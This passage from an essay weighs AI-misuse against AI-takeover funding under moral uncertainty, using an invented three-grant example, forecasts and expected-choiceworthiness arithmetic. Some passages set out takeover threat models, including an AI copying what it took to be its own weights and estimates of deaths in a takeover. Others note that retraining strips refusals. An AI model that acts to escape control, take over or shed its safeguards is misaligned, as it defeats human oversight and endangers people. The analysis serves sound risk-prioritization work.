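# Dividing effort between AI misuse and AI takeover when unsure how much future generations count

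## Two moral views and one budget: the problem and a running example

People who try to reduce catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence worry about two main dangers. Humans might use AI to cause a disaster, for instance by designing a disease more contagious and more deadly than anything in nature. Or AI systems might take control of the world and leave humans unable to get it back. Money spent on one danger is mostly money not spent on the other, so funders have to choose a balance. The right balance depends partly on factual questions about how likely each disaster is and how far a given sum would lower the odds. It also depends on ethics, especially on how much future generations count. A pandemic that kills a billion people and leaves the rest to rebuild is bad in a different way from a takeover that closes off humanity's future for good. The size of that difference depends on whether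 future people matter as much as those alive now.

Many donors are unsure how much future generations count, but they have to spend the money anyway. Philosophers have proposed several procedures for such cases, and some funders have begun to use them. Some procedures average the rival moral views, some use imaginary delegates who vote or bargain on behalf of each view, and some divide the budget. The sums have become large. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's November 2026 stock market debut. Which causes the new AI fortunes will fund is still largely undecided.

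### Uncertainty about what matters

Suppose a government is deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. Its members are certain that the tax would make people alive now poorer and people living later better off, but they are unsure whether to pass it because they do not know how to weigh one group against the other. This case comes from *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), a book on how to act in such a position. Moral uncertainty is doubt about what is right or valuable, and it would remain even if every factual question were answered.

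A credence is how likely a person thinks a claim or moral view is to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who finds a view fairly convincing but sees how it might be wrong could have a credence of 0.8 in it. MacAskill and colleagues do not assume that people's credences are this exact, and they think their arguments would work just as well with vague ones.

On the present-generation view, effects on people alive today should set priorities. On the longtermist view, people who may live in the far future count as much as people alive now, and because there could be so many of them, effects on them usually dominate. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a strong form of the longtermist view, that impact on the far future (roughly, everything more than a century away) is the most important feature of what people do today.

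In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) draws much the same line between a "person-affecting" perspective, which considers only the interests of existing people, and an "impersonal" one, which includes every generation that might come to exist. He asks when to launch superintelligent AI and answers only from the person-affecting perspective. When a critic objected to this in a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it might be a component of a more complex and more plausible view. The reply is a fair example of moral uncertainty in practice, in which a person takes a view seriously enough to work out its consequences without quite believing it.

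Someone might take a position in between and count a future person at a tenth or a thousandth of a present one. But the number of possible future people is so large that they usually dominate even at a thousandth, so most of these compromises give longtermist answers. The budget depends mainly on how much one doubts that people who do not exist yet should carry this kind of weight at all.

### Misuse and takeover

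Misuse means humans using AI to cause a catastrophe, and the main case here is an engineered pandemic. AI can help with one by explaining procedures, troubleshooting failed laboratory steps and supplying some of the practical know-how that people usually learn through lab work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. It is harder to say how much this raises the real risk, since a would-be attacker must still get equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures.

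Takeover means AI systems gaining control of the world against human wishes. The usual argument for taking it seriously is that an AI agent could pursue almost any goal better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off, so a sufficiently capable agent whose goals differ from its designers' would have a reason to push humans aside. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. They also use a broader term, loss of control, for any case where AI systems operate outside human control and there is, in the words of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), "no clear path to regaining control". This includes people gradually handing over decisions until they cannot take them back. Takeover is the narrower case in which AI systems actively undermine human control.

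The boundary with misuse is also somewhat blurred. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) use "misuse" mainly for humans using an obedient, superhuman AI to seize power, which would look much like a takeover with a person in charge. They also argue that reducing one danger can increase the other. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers or users want, and a system that reliably does what its users want will also do it for malicious users. A donor therefore cannot assume that all spending on "AI safety" lowers both risks.

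### Disasters that end and disasters that last

The British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people think the difference between peace and the war that kills 99% is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing everyone would also end a history that might otherwise continue for another billion years.

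With about 8 billion people alive, going from peace to 99% killed means 7.92 billion deaths, and going from 99% to 100% means another 80 million. If only present people count, the first step is 99 times as bad as the last. If future people count equally, the last step also prevents the lives of everyone who would have descended from the survivors. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which quotes Parfit's example, puts that loss at about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, a deliberately conservative figure that assumes a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years. That is more than a million times the number of deaths in the first step.

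The public does not seem to reason as Parfit did. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, put such questions to 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. They thought humanity should prevent its own extinction, but did not see it as uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which people could recover. This fits the present-generation way of counting, although people may well answer this way without a settled view about future generations.

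A disaster can be permanent without killing everyone. Greaves and MacAskill consider the objection that the effects of present actions fade with time, so nobody can do much for the far future. They accept this for many decisions, but not when the world might soon settle into one of several very long-lasting states, because a small action now can then decide which one. Extinction is such a state. Rule by a superintelligent AI could be another, since software does not age, can copy itself and could monitor all of society for signs of revolt. Large numbers of people, or of AI systems whose welfare matters, might live under that rule for a very long time. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) nonetheless treats both misaligned takeover and extinction as futures of roughly zero value, and the example below does the same.

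### The three-grant example

A donor has $100 million to divide among three grants. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Returns are constant, so half the money buys half the effect. The long-term future contains 10¹⁶ lives. The donor has 80% credence in the present-generation view and 20% in the longtermist view, and is certain about the facts, so the only difficulty is moral uncertainty.

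The misuse grant pays for work against engineered pandemics. If it gets the whole $100 million, it lowers the chance of a pandemic that kills 1 billion people by 2 in 100,000. One in 1,000 such pandemics ends civilization for good, and humanity recovers from the rest.

If the takeover grant gets the whole budget, it lowers the chance of a takeover by 1 in 1,000,000. In this example, a takeover kills 4 billion people and always ends the valuable future. The reduction per dollar matches estimates by Greaves and MacAskill, who put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more and guess that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of that risk. That is a cut of 1 in 100,000 for ten times the money. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists for such figures.

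The third grant funds a shared safeguard, better security for AI models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Someone who steals the weights can remove the protections that stop the model from helping with weapons, so good security hinders misuse. It may also hinder takeover, because an AI system that could copy its own weights to outside computers would be hard to contain. Bengio and colleagues mention a laboratory study in which a model copied to a new server what it had been led to believe were its own weights. The safeguard's benefits in this example are assumed rather than calculated.

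Multiplying the change in probability by the number of lives gives the expected lives saved.

| Use of the whole $100 million | Expected present lives saved | Expected future lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse grant | 2/100,000 × 1 billion = 20,000 | 2/100,000 × 1/1,000 × 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10⁸ |
| Takeover grant | 1/1,000,000 × 4 billion = 4,000 | 1/1,000,000 × 10¹⁶ = 10¹⁰ |
| Shared safeguard | 14,000 (stipulated) | 6 × 10⁹ (stipulated) |

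These figures are averages over possible outcomes. The takeover grant has only a one-in-a-million chance of changing whether a takeover occurs. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that insecticide-treated bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, so $100 million of bednets would save about 25,000 people. The misuse grant comes close to that at $5,000 per present life, while the takeover grant costs $25,000.

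On the present-generation view, only the column of present lives counts, and the misuse grant beats the takeover grant by 5 to 1. On the longtermist view, both columns count, but the present lives are too few to alter the result, and the takeover grant wins by 50 to 1.

A takeover is worse than the pandemic on either view. It kills four times as many people and is a thousand times as likely to destroy the long-term future. But the misuse grant reduces the probability of its event by twenty times as much (20 in a million against 1 in a million). For present lives, the ratio is therefore 20/4, or 5 to 1 in favour of the misuse grant. For future lives, it is 1,000/20, or 50 to 1 in favour of the takeover grant.

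Neither moral view ranks the shared safeguard first. It achieves 70% of what the misuse grant does for present people and 60% of what the takeover grant does for future people. But it is a better compromise than splitting the money evenly between those two grants, which would save 12,000 present lives and 5.1 × 10⁹ future lives, fewer of each than the safeguard would.

The invented size of the future hardly affects the rankings. Greaves and MacAskill use 10¹⁴ future lives as their most cautious figure and 10²⁴ as their main one, and with either number the takeover grant would still be 50 times as good on the longtermist view. The choice changes only how far future lives outnumber present ones. The guess that 1 pandemic in 1,000 is beyond recovery matters much more to the ranking. If the figure were 1 in 20, the misuse grant would save 10¹⁰ future lives, exactly as many as the takeover grant,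 and the longtermist view would no longer favor putting takeover first.

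## How each view ranks misuse and takeover

A moral view does not by itself determine whether misuse or takeover comes first, because either disaster could kill billions of people alive today or ruin the long-term future. The three-grant example fits the common assumption that a donor who cares mainly about the present generation will put misuse first and a longtermist will put takeover first, but only because of the numbers in it.

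### What present people would pay to be safer

To work out how much a government should spend to lower a risk of death, economists usually look at what people already pay for small gains in safety, such as the higher wages they give up by taking safer jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million for a change that saves one of them on average. Economists call that $7 million the value of a statistical life.

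In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They propose a ten-year package of US government measures that would cost less than $400 billion, and they expect it to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Because the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that amount, or about 181,500 American lives across the population. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year, as if the whole benefit arrived at the end of the decade, reduces this to $646 billion.

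About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. For them alone, the package is worth roughly $517 billion, still more than it costs. The weak point is the assumption that the package would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which means preventing a catastrophe in 1 out of every 1,000 worlds like this one. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure mainly by saying that it is a low bar. Their own best guess is 0.5 points.

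A donor cannot get a ranking from this result, because Shulman and Thornley price a single package. The items they list add up to $319.6 billion, of which about $300 billion is for pandemic defenses and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. But because the AI budget is so small, AI work has to achieve very little to be worth including. If a risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points is spread evenly over $400 billion, each $10 billion reduces risk by 1 in 40,000. Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century, or about 1% per decade. On that figure, AI safety work would beat the package's average if its $10 billion removed more than about 0.25% of the decade's AI risk.

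Pandemic defenses have one clear advantage for people alive now because they also work against natural outbreaks. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the chance in any year is roughly 1%. Defenses that cut that chance to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley expect the defenses they propose to cost. Nobody can make the same argument for work on takeover, since there is no past frequency from which to estimate the chance.

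Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers AI alone and gives future generations no weight in his main calculation. He assumes that there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone about ten years from now, that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With each life valued at $10 million, optimal spending in his model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. When Jones ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the runs because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

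The 15.8% is hard to square with Jones's own inputs. GDP per person is about $85,000, so ten years of spending at that rate would cost each American around $134,000. The risk would fall from 1% to 0.67%, a gain worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption while treating ten years of income as a single unit. By the same arithmetic, even the first dollars spent would each buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Jones's simpler opening calculation does hold up. People who value their lives at $10 million would each pay $100,000 to eliminate a 1% risk of death. Present people therefore have a great deal at stake, and whether spending makes sense for them depends on how much it reduces the risk. Jones treats malicious humans and superintelligent AI as one risk, so his model gives no reason to prefer work on either.

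### Forecasts of deaths

The most detailed estimate of deaths from AI-assisted pandemics covers only attacks by individuals and very small groups. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, starts with the number of people who could make a dangerous virus and evade the authorities. He multiplies this by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow, about 2.5 million on average in his central case. He gets 2,000 expected deaths a year when attackers have no advanced AI help.

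Righetti then supposes that AI can help an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and can help plan the attack. Expected deaths rise to 14,000 a year if nobody adds new safeguards. Eleven reviewers, including five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), gave a median estimate of 8,000. Righetti's own 90% range for the higher-risk case runs from 1,200 to 305,000.

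Safeguards could remove much of the added danger. In July 2025, biology and biosecurity experts who took part in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. They raised it to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. If developers also protected their models and companies screened orders for synthetic DNA, they put it at 0.4%. This is encouraging for a misuse grant, because saving 20,000 people in Righetti's higher-risk case would mean preventing about a seventh of the deaths expected from attacks over ten years, and the experts thought the two safeguards together could remove nearly three-quarters of the risk. It is unclear how much of that reduction $100 million could buy, since both measures depend on companies and governments.

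A later laboratory trial gave forecasters some reason to lower their estimates. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with access to both AI models and the internet, 5.2% completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict them for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median guess for the AI group was 27%. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimate covered any human-caused outbreak, including a laboratory accident, that killed 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage.

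But *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) pointed out that the novices used models from the summer of 2025, and that scientists have since used AI to produce new viruses. The forecasters said they would raise the figure to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

For larger disasters, the experts cited in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) put the chance of an AI-linked catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's panel considered cases where AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. A 2% chance of at least 800 million deaths is at least 16 million expected deaths by 2050, or well over half a million a year, which is more than 40 times Righetti's figure of 14,000. Some of those deaths might come from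 pandemics that AI helped to cause rather than from takeover. Even if takeover accounts for only a tenth of them, it is a larger threat to people alive today than lone attackers with viruses.

Other surveys give much higher numbers, largely because they ask about smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that expensive would count even if nobody died. They also saw a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm within those five years, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).

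The death toll of a takeover is even less certain than its likelihood. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction. An AI with complete control and no interest in humans would probably kill them as a side effect of covering the planet with industry. But keeping them alive would take less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even slight concern for humans might save them, and Greenblatt thinks an AI would more likely than not have that much. Many people could still die in the struggle for control, whatever the AI wanted to do afterwards.

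In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects an AI takeover to cause either fairly few deaths or extinction, with little in between. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and would either stop the AI early or lose the armies, hospitals and power grids that kept everyone else alive. He estimates that a takeover would kill 89% of people on average.

In the three-grant example, a takeover kills 4 billion people, half of the world's population. If Levin is right, the takeover grant would save about 7,100 present lives instead of 4,000. Even if a takeover killed everyone, the grant would save 8,000, far fewer than the misuse grant's 20,000. Disagreements about how deadly a takeover would be can at most double the grant's score, while estimates of how likely a takeover is and how much money helps can differ by a factor of ten or more. But if a takeover left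 nearly everyone alive, the grant would save few lives, and a donor with the present-generation view would have to decide how bad it is for people to lose control of their world.

### Extinction and who runs the future

In May 2026, longtermists debated their priorities on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) observed that people who once worked to prevent extinction now often worry about other things, such as a small group of humans using AI to seize extreme power. She was not sure the change was justified.

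A longtermist starts from the premise that it is very hard to affect the distant future on purpose. The effects of most actions fade, often within a few years, but extinction is permanent. So she has reason to concentrate on whatever is most likely to kill everyone, which many longtermists think is misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its designers did not intend. Humanity could probably recover even from a shock that killed most people, but an AI that found humans in its way might kill the survivors on purpose. It might also have no use for people, whereas humans who misuse AI usually have some use for other humans.

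Hutchinson mostly uses "misuse" here to mean power grabs. She counts biological attacks with AI among the extinction risks and treats work against them as another way to focus on extinction. Her argument implies that an AI takeover ranks well above a human dictatorship, but above pandemics only to the extent that people would recover from a pandemic.

She also gives reasons for the shift. Ten years ago it seemed possible that AI would not understand human goals at all, but today's models understand vague instructions rather well. More people work on alignment than before, so one more person may add less. AI has progressed quickly enough that governments may not adapt in time, but slowly enough for ambitious people to make plans. Advanced AI might also make it possible for a dictator to never die, and such a dictator could hold power far longer than past ones did. Hutchinson came to give dangers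 other than extinction somewhat more weight than before, though she worried that she was partly following fashion.

MacAskill replied the next day that AI safety is mostly not about extinction. He thinks the human species would survive in most cases where AI disempowers humanity, and he later put the chance that it would last past 2100 at 80% or perhaps more. His reason is close to Greenblatt's. He estimates that all of current civilization uses about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so even a few AIs with a slight wish to keep humans around could spare what that takes. He also thinks the AI itself would spread into space in essentially all of these cases. On his account, there will almost certainly be a long-term future, and people who work on AI safety are trying to influence who guides it. Even if a pandemic killed everyone, he expects that another species capable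 of technology would probably evolve while the Earth was still habitable.

MacAskill therefore estimated a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He estimated a more than 50% chance that an event in that period will meaningfully change the long-term value of civilization, though he would give a lower figure for a change that anyone could predict.

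The first of these figures concerns whether there will be a civilization in space, but longtermists also care how good it will be. A galaxy full of machines that do nothing worthwhile could be almost as great a loss as an empty one. MacAskill's own *Better Futures* treats a misaligned takeover as a future worth roughly zero. Someone who accepts both the figure and that valuation still has the full longtermist reason to prevent takeover. MacAskill's point about new species makes pandemics less important compared with takeover, because even a pandemic that killed every human might not destroy the whole future.

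A commenter, Ben Millwood, questioned whether extinction is as special as Hutchinson thinks. Preventing extinction this decade matters for the very long run only if the risk later falls and stays low, because otherwise extinction is only delayed. People who expect the risk to fall usually cite space settlement, and Millwood pointed out that settlers might take today's values and political systems with them and make those permanent too. If so, a human dictatorship formed this century could last about as long as the species.

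To show how priorities were shifting, MacAskill also shared a survey from the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. Attendees ranked nine causes by where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risk fifth. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to respond may not have been typical. The ranking also depends on where an extra person would be most useful, and he estimates that AI safety already gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labor as work against extreme human power. An attendee could therefore have ranked takeover second and still thought it the greatest danger. The survey is weak evidence that longtermists who follow these issues put takeover above pandemics, and it doesn't show whether they are right.

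### When alignment work helps the wrong people

A grant to reduce takeover risk would probably fund some alignment research, which may increase misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are concerned that anyone with enough access to a model can use alignment techniques to give it different goals. They concede that the idea of alignment does not itself imply more misuse, since an AI aligned with the interests of everyone who matters morally would not help one person attack the rest.

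Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common training method. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers use its predictions to train the original model. Companies use this method to make a model refuse dangerous requests, but someone who could retrain the model could use it to reward complying instead. A small amount of further training can undo the refusals. The developers of constitutional AI, a variant in which a model supplies the feedback, acknowledged that their work also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

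Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that an AI without any alignment is a poor weapon because nobody could count on it to carry out a complicated plan. Alignment training makes it reliable. Training a model to be helpful and honest also makes its answers to dangerous questions more useful unless it reliably refuses to answer them, and users keep finding ways around refusals. Safety research also aims to build AI systems that let people correct them, but a thief or a dictator could correct such a system too.

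The two philosophers examine only a few techniques, thinking mostly of a future AI that surpasses humans at almost every intellectual task, and they call their conclusion speculative. They do not estimate the size of the effect. In the three-grant example, if the takeover grant also raised the chance of the billion-death pandemic by 4 in a million, it would cause 4,000 deaths in expectation among people alive today, which would cancel its entire benefit to them. On the longtermist view, the same side effect would cancel less than half a percent of the grant's benefit, because so few pandemics in the example are beyond recovery.

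A longtermist would worry more that obedient AI could help a person or group take over the world permanently. If the takeover grant raised the chance of this by 1 in a million, and if such a takeover were as bad for the future as rule by AI, the added risk would cancel out the grant's benefit. The longtermist would then do more good by funding work that makes both kinds of takeover less likely.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think such work exists. Research on robustness tries to keep a model's behavior stable when users try to trick it, and gives attackers no obvious new tool. They also favor measures that slow the race between developers, require outside experts to assess risks before a model's release, and make companies liable for harm. They are less sure about publishing the weights of powerful models, which helps independent safety researchers and keeps power from gathering in a few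 hands but also lets attackers remove the safeguards. Better security for model weights, the shared safeguard in the example, fits their argument well.

### Where the rankings flip

In the three-grant example, a single changed number can reverse either ranking.

| What changes | Figure in the example | The ranking flips at | New first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in takeover risk from the takeover grant | 1 in a million | More than 5 in a million | Takeover, on the present-generation view |
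| Share of the future's value that takeover destroys | All of it | Under 2% | Misuse, on the longtermist view |
| Share of billion-death pandemics that end civilization | 1 in 1,000 | More than 1 in 20 | Misuse, on the longtermist view |

The first reversal point is where the two grants save the same number of present people. Cutting the risk of an event that kills 4 billion people by 5 in a million saves 20,000 people, as many as the misuse grant. With Levin's estimate of deaths, a cut of about 2.8 in a million would be enough.

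Money might well achieve this much. At Shulman and Thornley's rates, $100 million lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.25 in a million on their cautious figure and by 1.25 in a million on their best guess. But those are averages over a $400 billion program, and the first well-chosen grants should do better. The example's 1 in a million is based on Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe. If the risk were above 0.5% and the money removed the same fraction of it, the takeover grant would come first on the present-generation view. The expert panel's estimate of 2% by 2050 is well above that, although it includes disasters other than takeover. A donor who cares only about people alive today could therefore reasonably put takeover first.

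The two longtermist reversal points depend on each other. The misuse grant reduces the chance of its disaster 20 times as much as the takeover grant does, so takeover stays first only if it destroys more than 20 times as much of the future, on average, as one of these pandemics. That threshold is 2% of the future's value if 1 pandemic in 1,000 ends civilization, and 20% if 1 in 100 does.

To put the loss from takeover below 2%, a person would need a very favorable view of AI-run futures, in which the AI systems, or whoever lived under them, had lives nearly as good as those humans would otherwise have created. The other longtermist reversal point is much easier to reach. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2008 survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophes. The median answers were a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100 and a 2% chance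 that one would cause human extinction. These answers suggest that about 1 in 5 such pandemics would cause extinction. At that rate, the misuse grant would save 4 × 10¹⁰ future lives, four times as many as the takeover grant.

The survey is old, and dividing one median by another is a rough method. Hutchinson's point about resilience also counts against such a high figure. Still, estimates of this number range from 1 in 1,000 or lower to 1 in 5, and the longtermist ranking of misuse and takeover changes within that range.

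When the same grant is best on both moral views, the donor's uncertainty between them matters little. Suppose the takeover grant cut the risk by 6 in a million and nothing else changed. It would save 24,000 present lives and 6 × 10¹⁰ future ones, more of each than any other grant. All the money would then go to takeover whether the donor averaged the views, let imaginary delegates vote, or gave each view its own share of the budget. If instead more than 1 pandemic in 20 ended civilization, the misuse grant would be best on both views and all the money would go to misuse.

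Shulman and Thornley think governments are in a similar position. They argue that funding every measure that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy would. The main exceptions are projects that do little for people alive now, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilization. With the example's original numbers, the two views still disagree, so the donor needs some way to combine them.

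## Maximizing expected choiceworthiness and the fanaticism problem

The most prominent way to combine rival moral views is to average them. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favors it, expressed as a number. Under the rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), a donor takes an option's score on each theory, multiplies it by her credence in that theory and adds the results. She then chooses the option with the highest total. For an option A and theories T₁ to Tₙ, the total is

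EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

where C(T₁) is her credence in T₁ and CW₁(A) is A's score on T₁.

In the three-grant example, with credences of 80% and 20% and a life saved counting as one unit on either view, each grant's total is 0.8 × present lives + 0.2 × (present lives + future lives), which simplifies to present lives + 0.2 × future lives. Under MEC, the donor therefore acts exactly like someone who is sure that a future person counts one-fifth as much as a present one. That discount makes almost no difference, so the whole $100 million goes to work on preventing takeover.

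### Moral doubt as ordinary doubt

Someone who is unsure about the facts can weigh each outcome by how likely it is. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue that she should treat moral uncertainty the same way. People are unsure about biology, history and mathematics, and nobody thinks each subject needs its own theory of choice, so making an exception for ethics would need a reason.

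Even if basic moral truths hold necessarily, it can make sense to speak of a 20% chance that future people count. The digits of π are also necessary, but uncertainty about them matters in the usual way. If a bet pays $10 when the 1,000th digit is a 7, a person who has not looked it up should be willing to pay $1 for it.

People may not know whether their doubt is moral or empirical. MacAskill and Ord describe Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure that eating a person, in the moral sense of the word, is wrong, but unsure whether a chicken is a person. She cannot tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about which experiences make a creature a person. If the two doubts called for different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which one she had before deciding. A donor who doubts longtermism may likewise not know whether she doubts that future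 people count or that anything done now can reliably help them.

The case for averaging is strongest when the sensible option is not the best on any theory. For example, a doctor has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The whole dose would give the woman 50 units of welfare or the chimpanzee 100, while half a dose would give each of them 49. The doctor thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to count fully or not at all. Splitting the dose has an expected score of 73.5, compared with 50 for giving it all to either patient.

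A doctor who followed the theory she found most credible would never split the dose. MacAskill and Ord add that this simpler rule depends on how finely people divide up their theories. Under it, the donor in the three-grant example would give everything to misuse, because she has 80% credence in the present-generation view. If she then noticed that this view comes in five versions and gave each 16%, the longtermist view, at 20%, would become the most credible, and she would give everything to takeover instead.

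Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, reject maximizing expected choiceworthiness and similar rules. They think that what a person ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, however unsure she is about it. Even if they are right, a donor who does not know which theory is true cannot act on their view.

### Putting two theories on one scale

The formula adds up scores from different theories, so using it requires knowing how much a unit on one theory is worth on another. Philosophers call this an intertheoretic comparison. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) gives an example. One world has 4 people with 50 units of well-being each, and another has 16 people with 25 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's well-being, the larger population is better by 200 units. On the average view, it is worse by 25. If a unit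 counts the same on both views, someone with equal credence in them would choose the larger population. But nothing in the average view sets the size of its unit. Multiplying all its scores by a million would not change how it ranks the options, yet the smaller population would then come out ahead by more than 12 million units of expected choiceworthiness.

The two views in the three-grant example look easier to compare. They agree that saving a life is good and disagree only about whose lives count, so it seems natural to give a present person's life the same value under both. MacAskill and colleagues think the right comparison is obvious in cases like this one.

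It is less obvious once the donor asks why the present generation should come first. She might believe that people who do not exist yet do not count. Or she might believe that people have special duties to those who share the world with them, much as they do to friends and family. In that case, a present life could have more weight on the present-generation view than on the longtermist one. MacAskill and colleagues think such differences are real. They imagine a woman who once put her family first and now values everyone equally. She may have stopped believing that family ties add any value, or she may have come to regard everyone as family. She would rank her options the same way in either case, but much more would be at stake if she regards everyone as family.

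In the three-grant example, the takeover grant would still come first unless a present life counted at least about 100,000 times as much on the present-generation view as on the longtermist view. Above that ratio, the shared safeguard would beat the takeover grant, and above about 240,000 the misuse grant would come first.

Other reasons for favoring the present generation cannot be put into the formula. A theory built on rights or absolute prohibitions may rank the options without implying how much better one is than another. MacAskill and colleagues use the plain formula only for theories that share a unit, and rescale the scores of theories that don't.

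Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, object that one number per option is not enough. On a common-sense view, a person may sacrifice her legs to stop a runaway trolley from killing five strangers, or she may refuse. Kaczmarek and Lloyd explain this by separating how strongly a reason requires an act from how strongly it justifies one. Her claim over her own body can justify refusing without requiring it. Under MEC, she may do either only if the two options have equal expected choiceworthiness. Similarly, a donor might think that she is allowed but not required to favor her own generation, which a single score cannot express.

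### The three grants at different credences

Suppose both views value a present life equally, and let p be the donor's credence in the longtermist view. The misuse grant scores 20,000 + 2 × 10⁸p, the shared safeguard 14,000 + 6 × 10⁹p, and the takeover grant 4,000 + 10¹⁰p. The misuse grant scores highest if p is below about 1.0 in a million, the safeguard if p is between that and 2.5 in a million, and the takeover grant if p is higher.

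| Credence in the longtermist view | Misuse grant | Shared safeguard | Takeover grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in a million | **20,100** | 17,000 | 9,000 |
| 2 in a million | 20,400 | **26,000** | 24,000 |
| 10 in a million | 22,000 | 74,000 | **104,000** |
| 20% | 40 million | 1.2 billion | **2 billion** |

Like the split dose, the safeguard is a good compromise that comes first on neither view. But it maximizes expected choiceworthiness only within a very narrow range of credences in longtermism, far below those of any donor who takes longtermism seriously.

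Returns are constant in the example, so the best use of the first dollar is also the best use of the last, and the donor has no reason to divide the money. If returns diminished, she might divide it, but only because takeover work had become less productive. At 20% credence, she would start to fund the safeguard once another dollar of takeover work did less than 60% as much good as the first. She would not fund misuse work until that figure fell below 2%.

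The other grants would come first only if the future were very small. At 20% credence, takeover still comes first as long as the future contains more than 125 billion lives. With 7 billion births every century, humanity would reach that number in about 1,800 years.

### How the total view takes over

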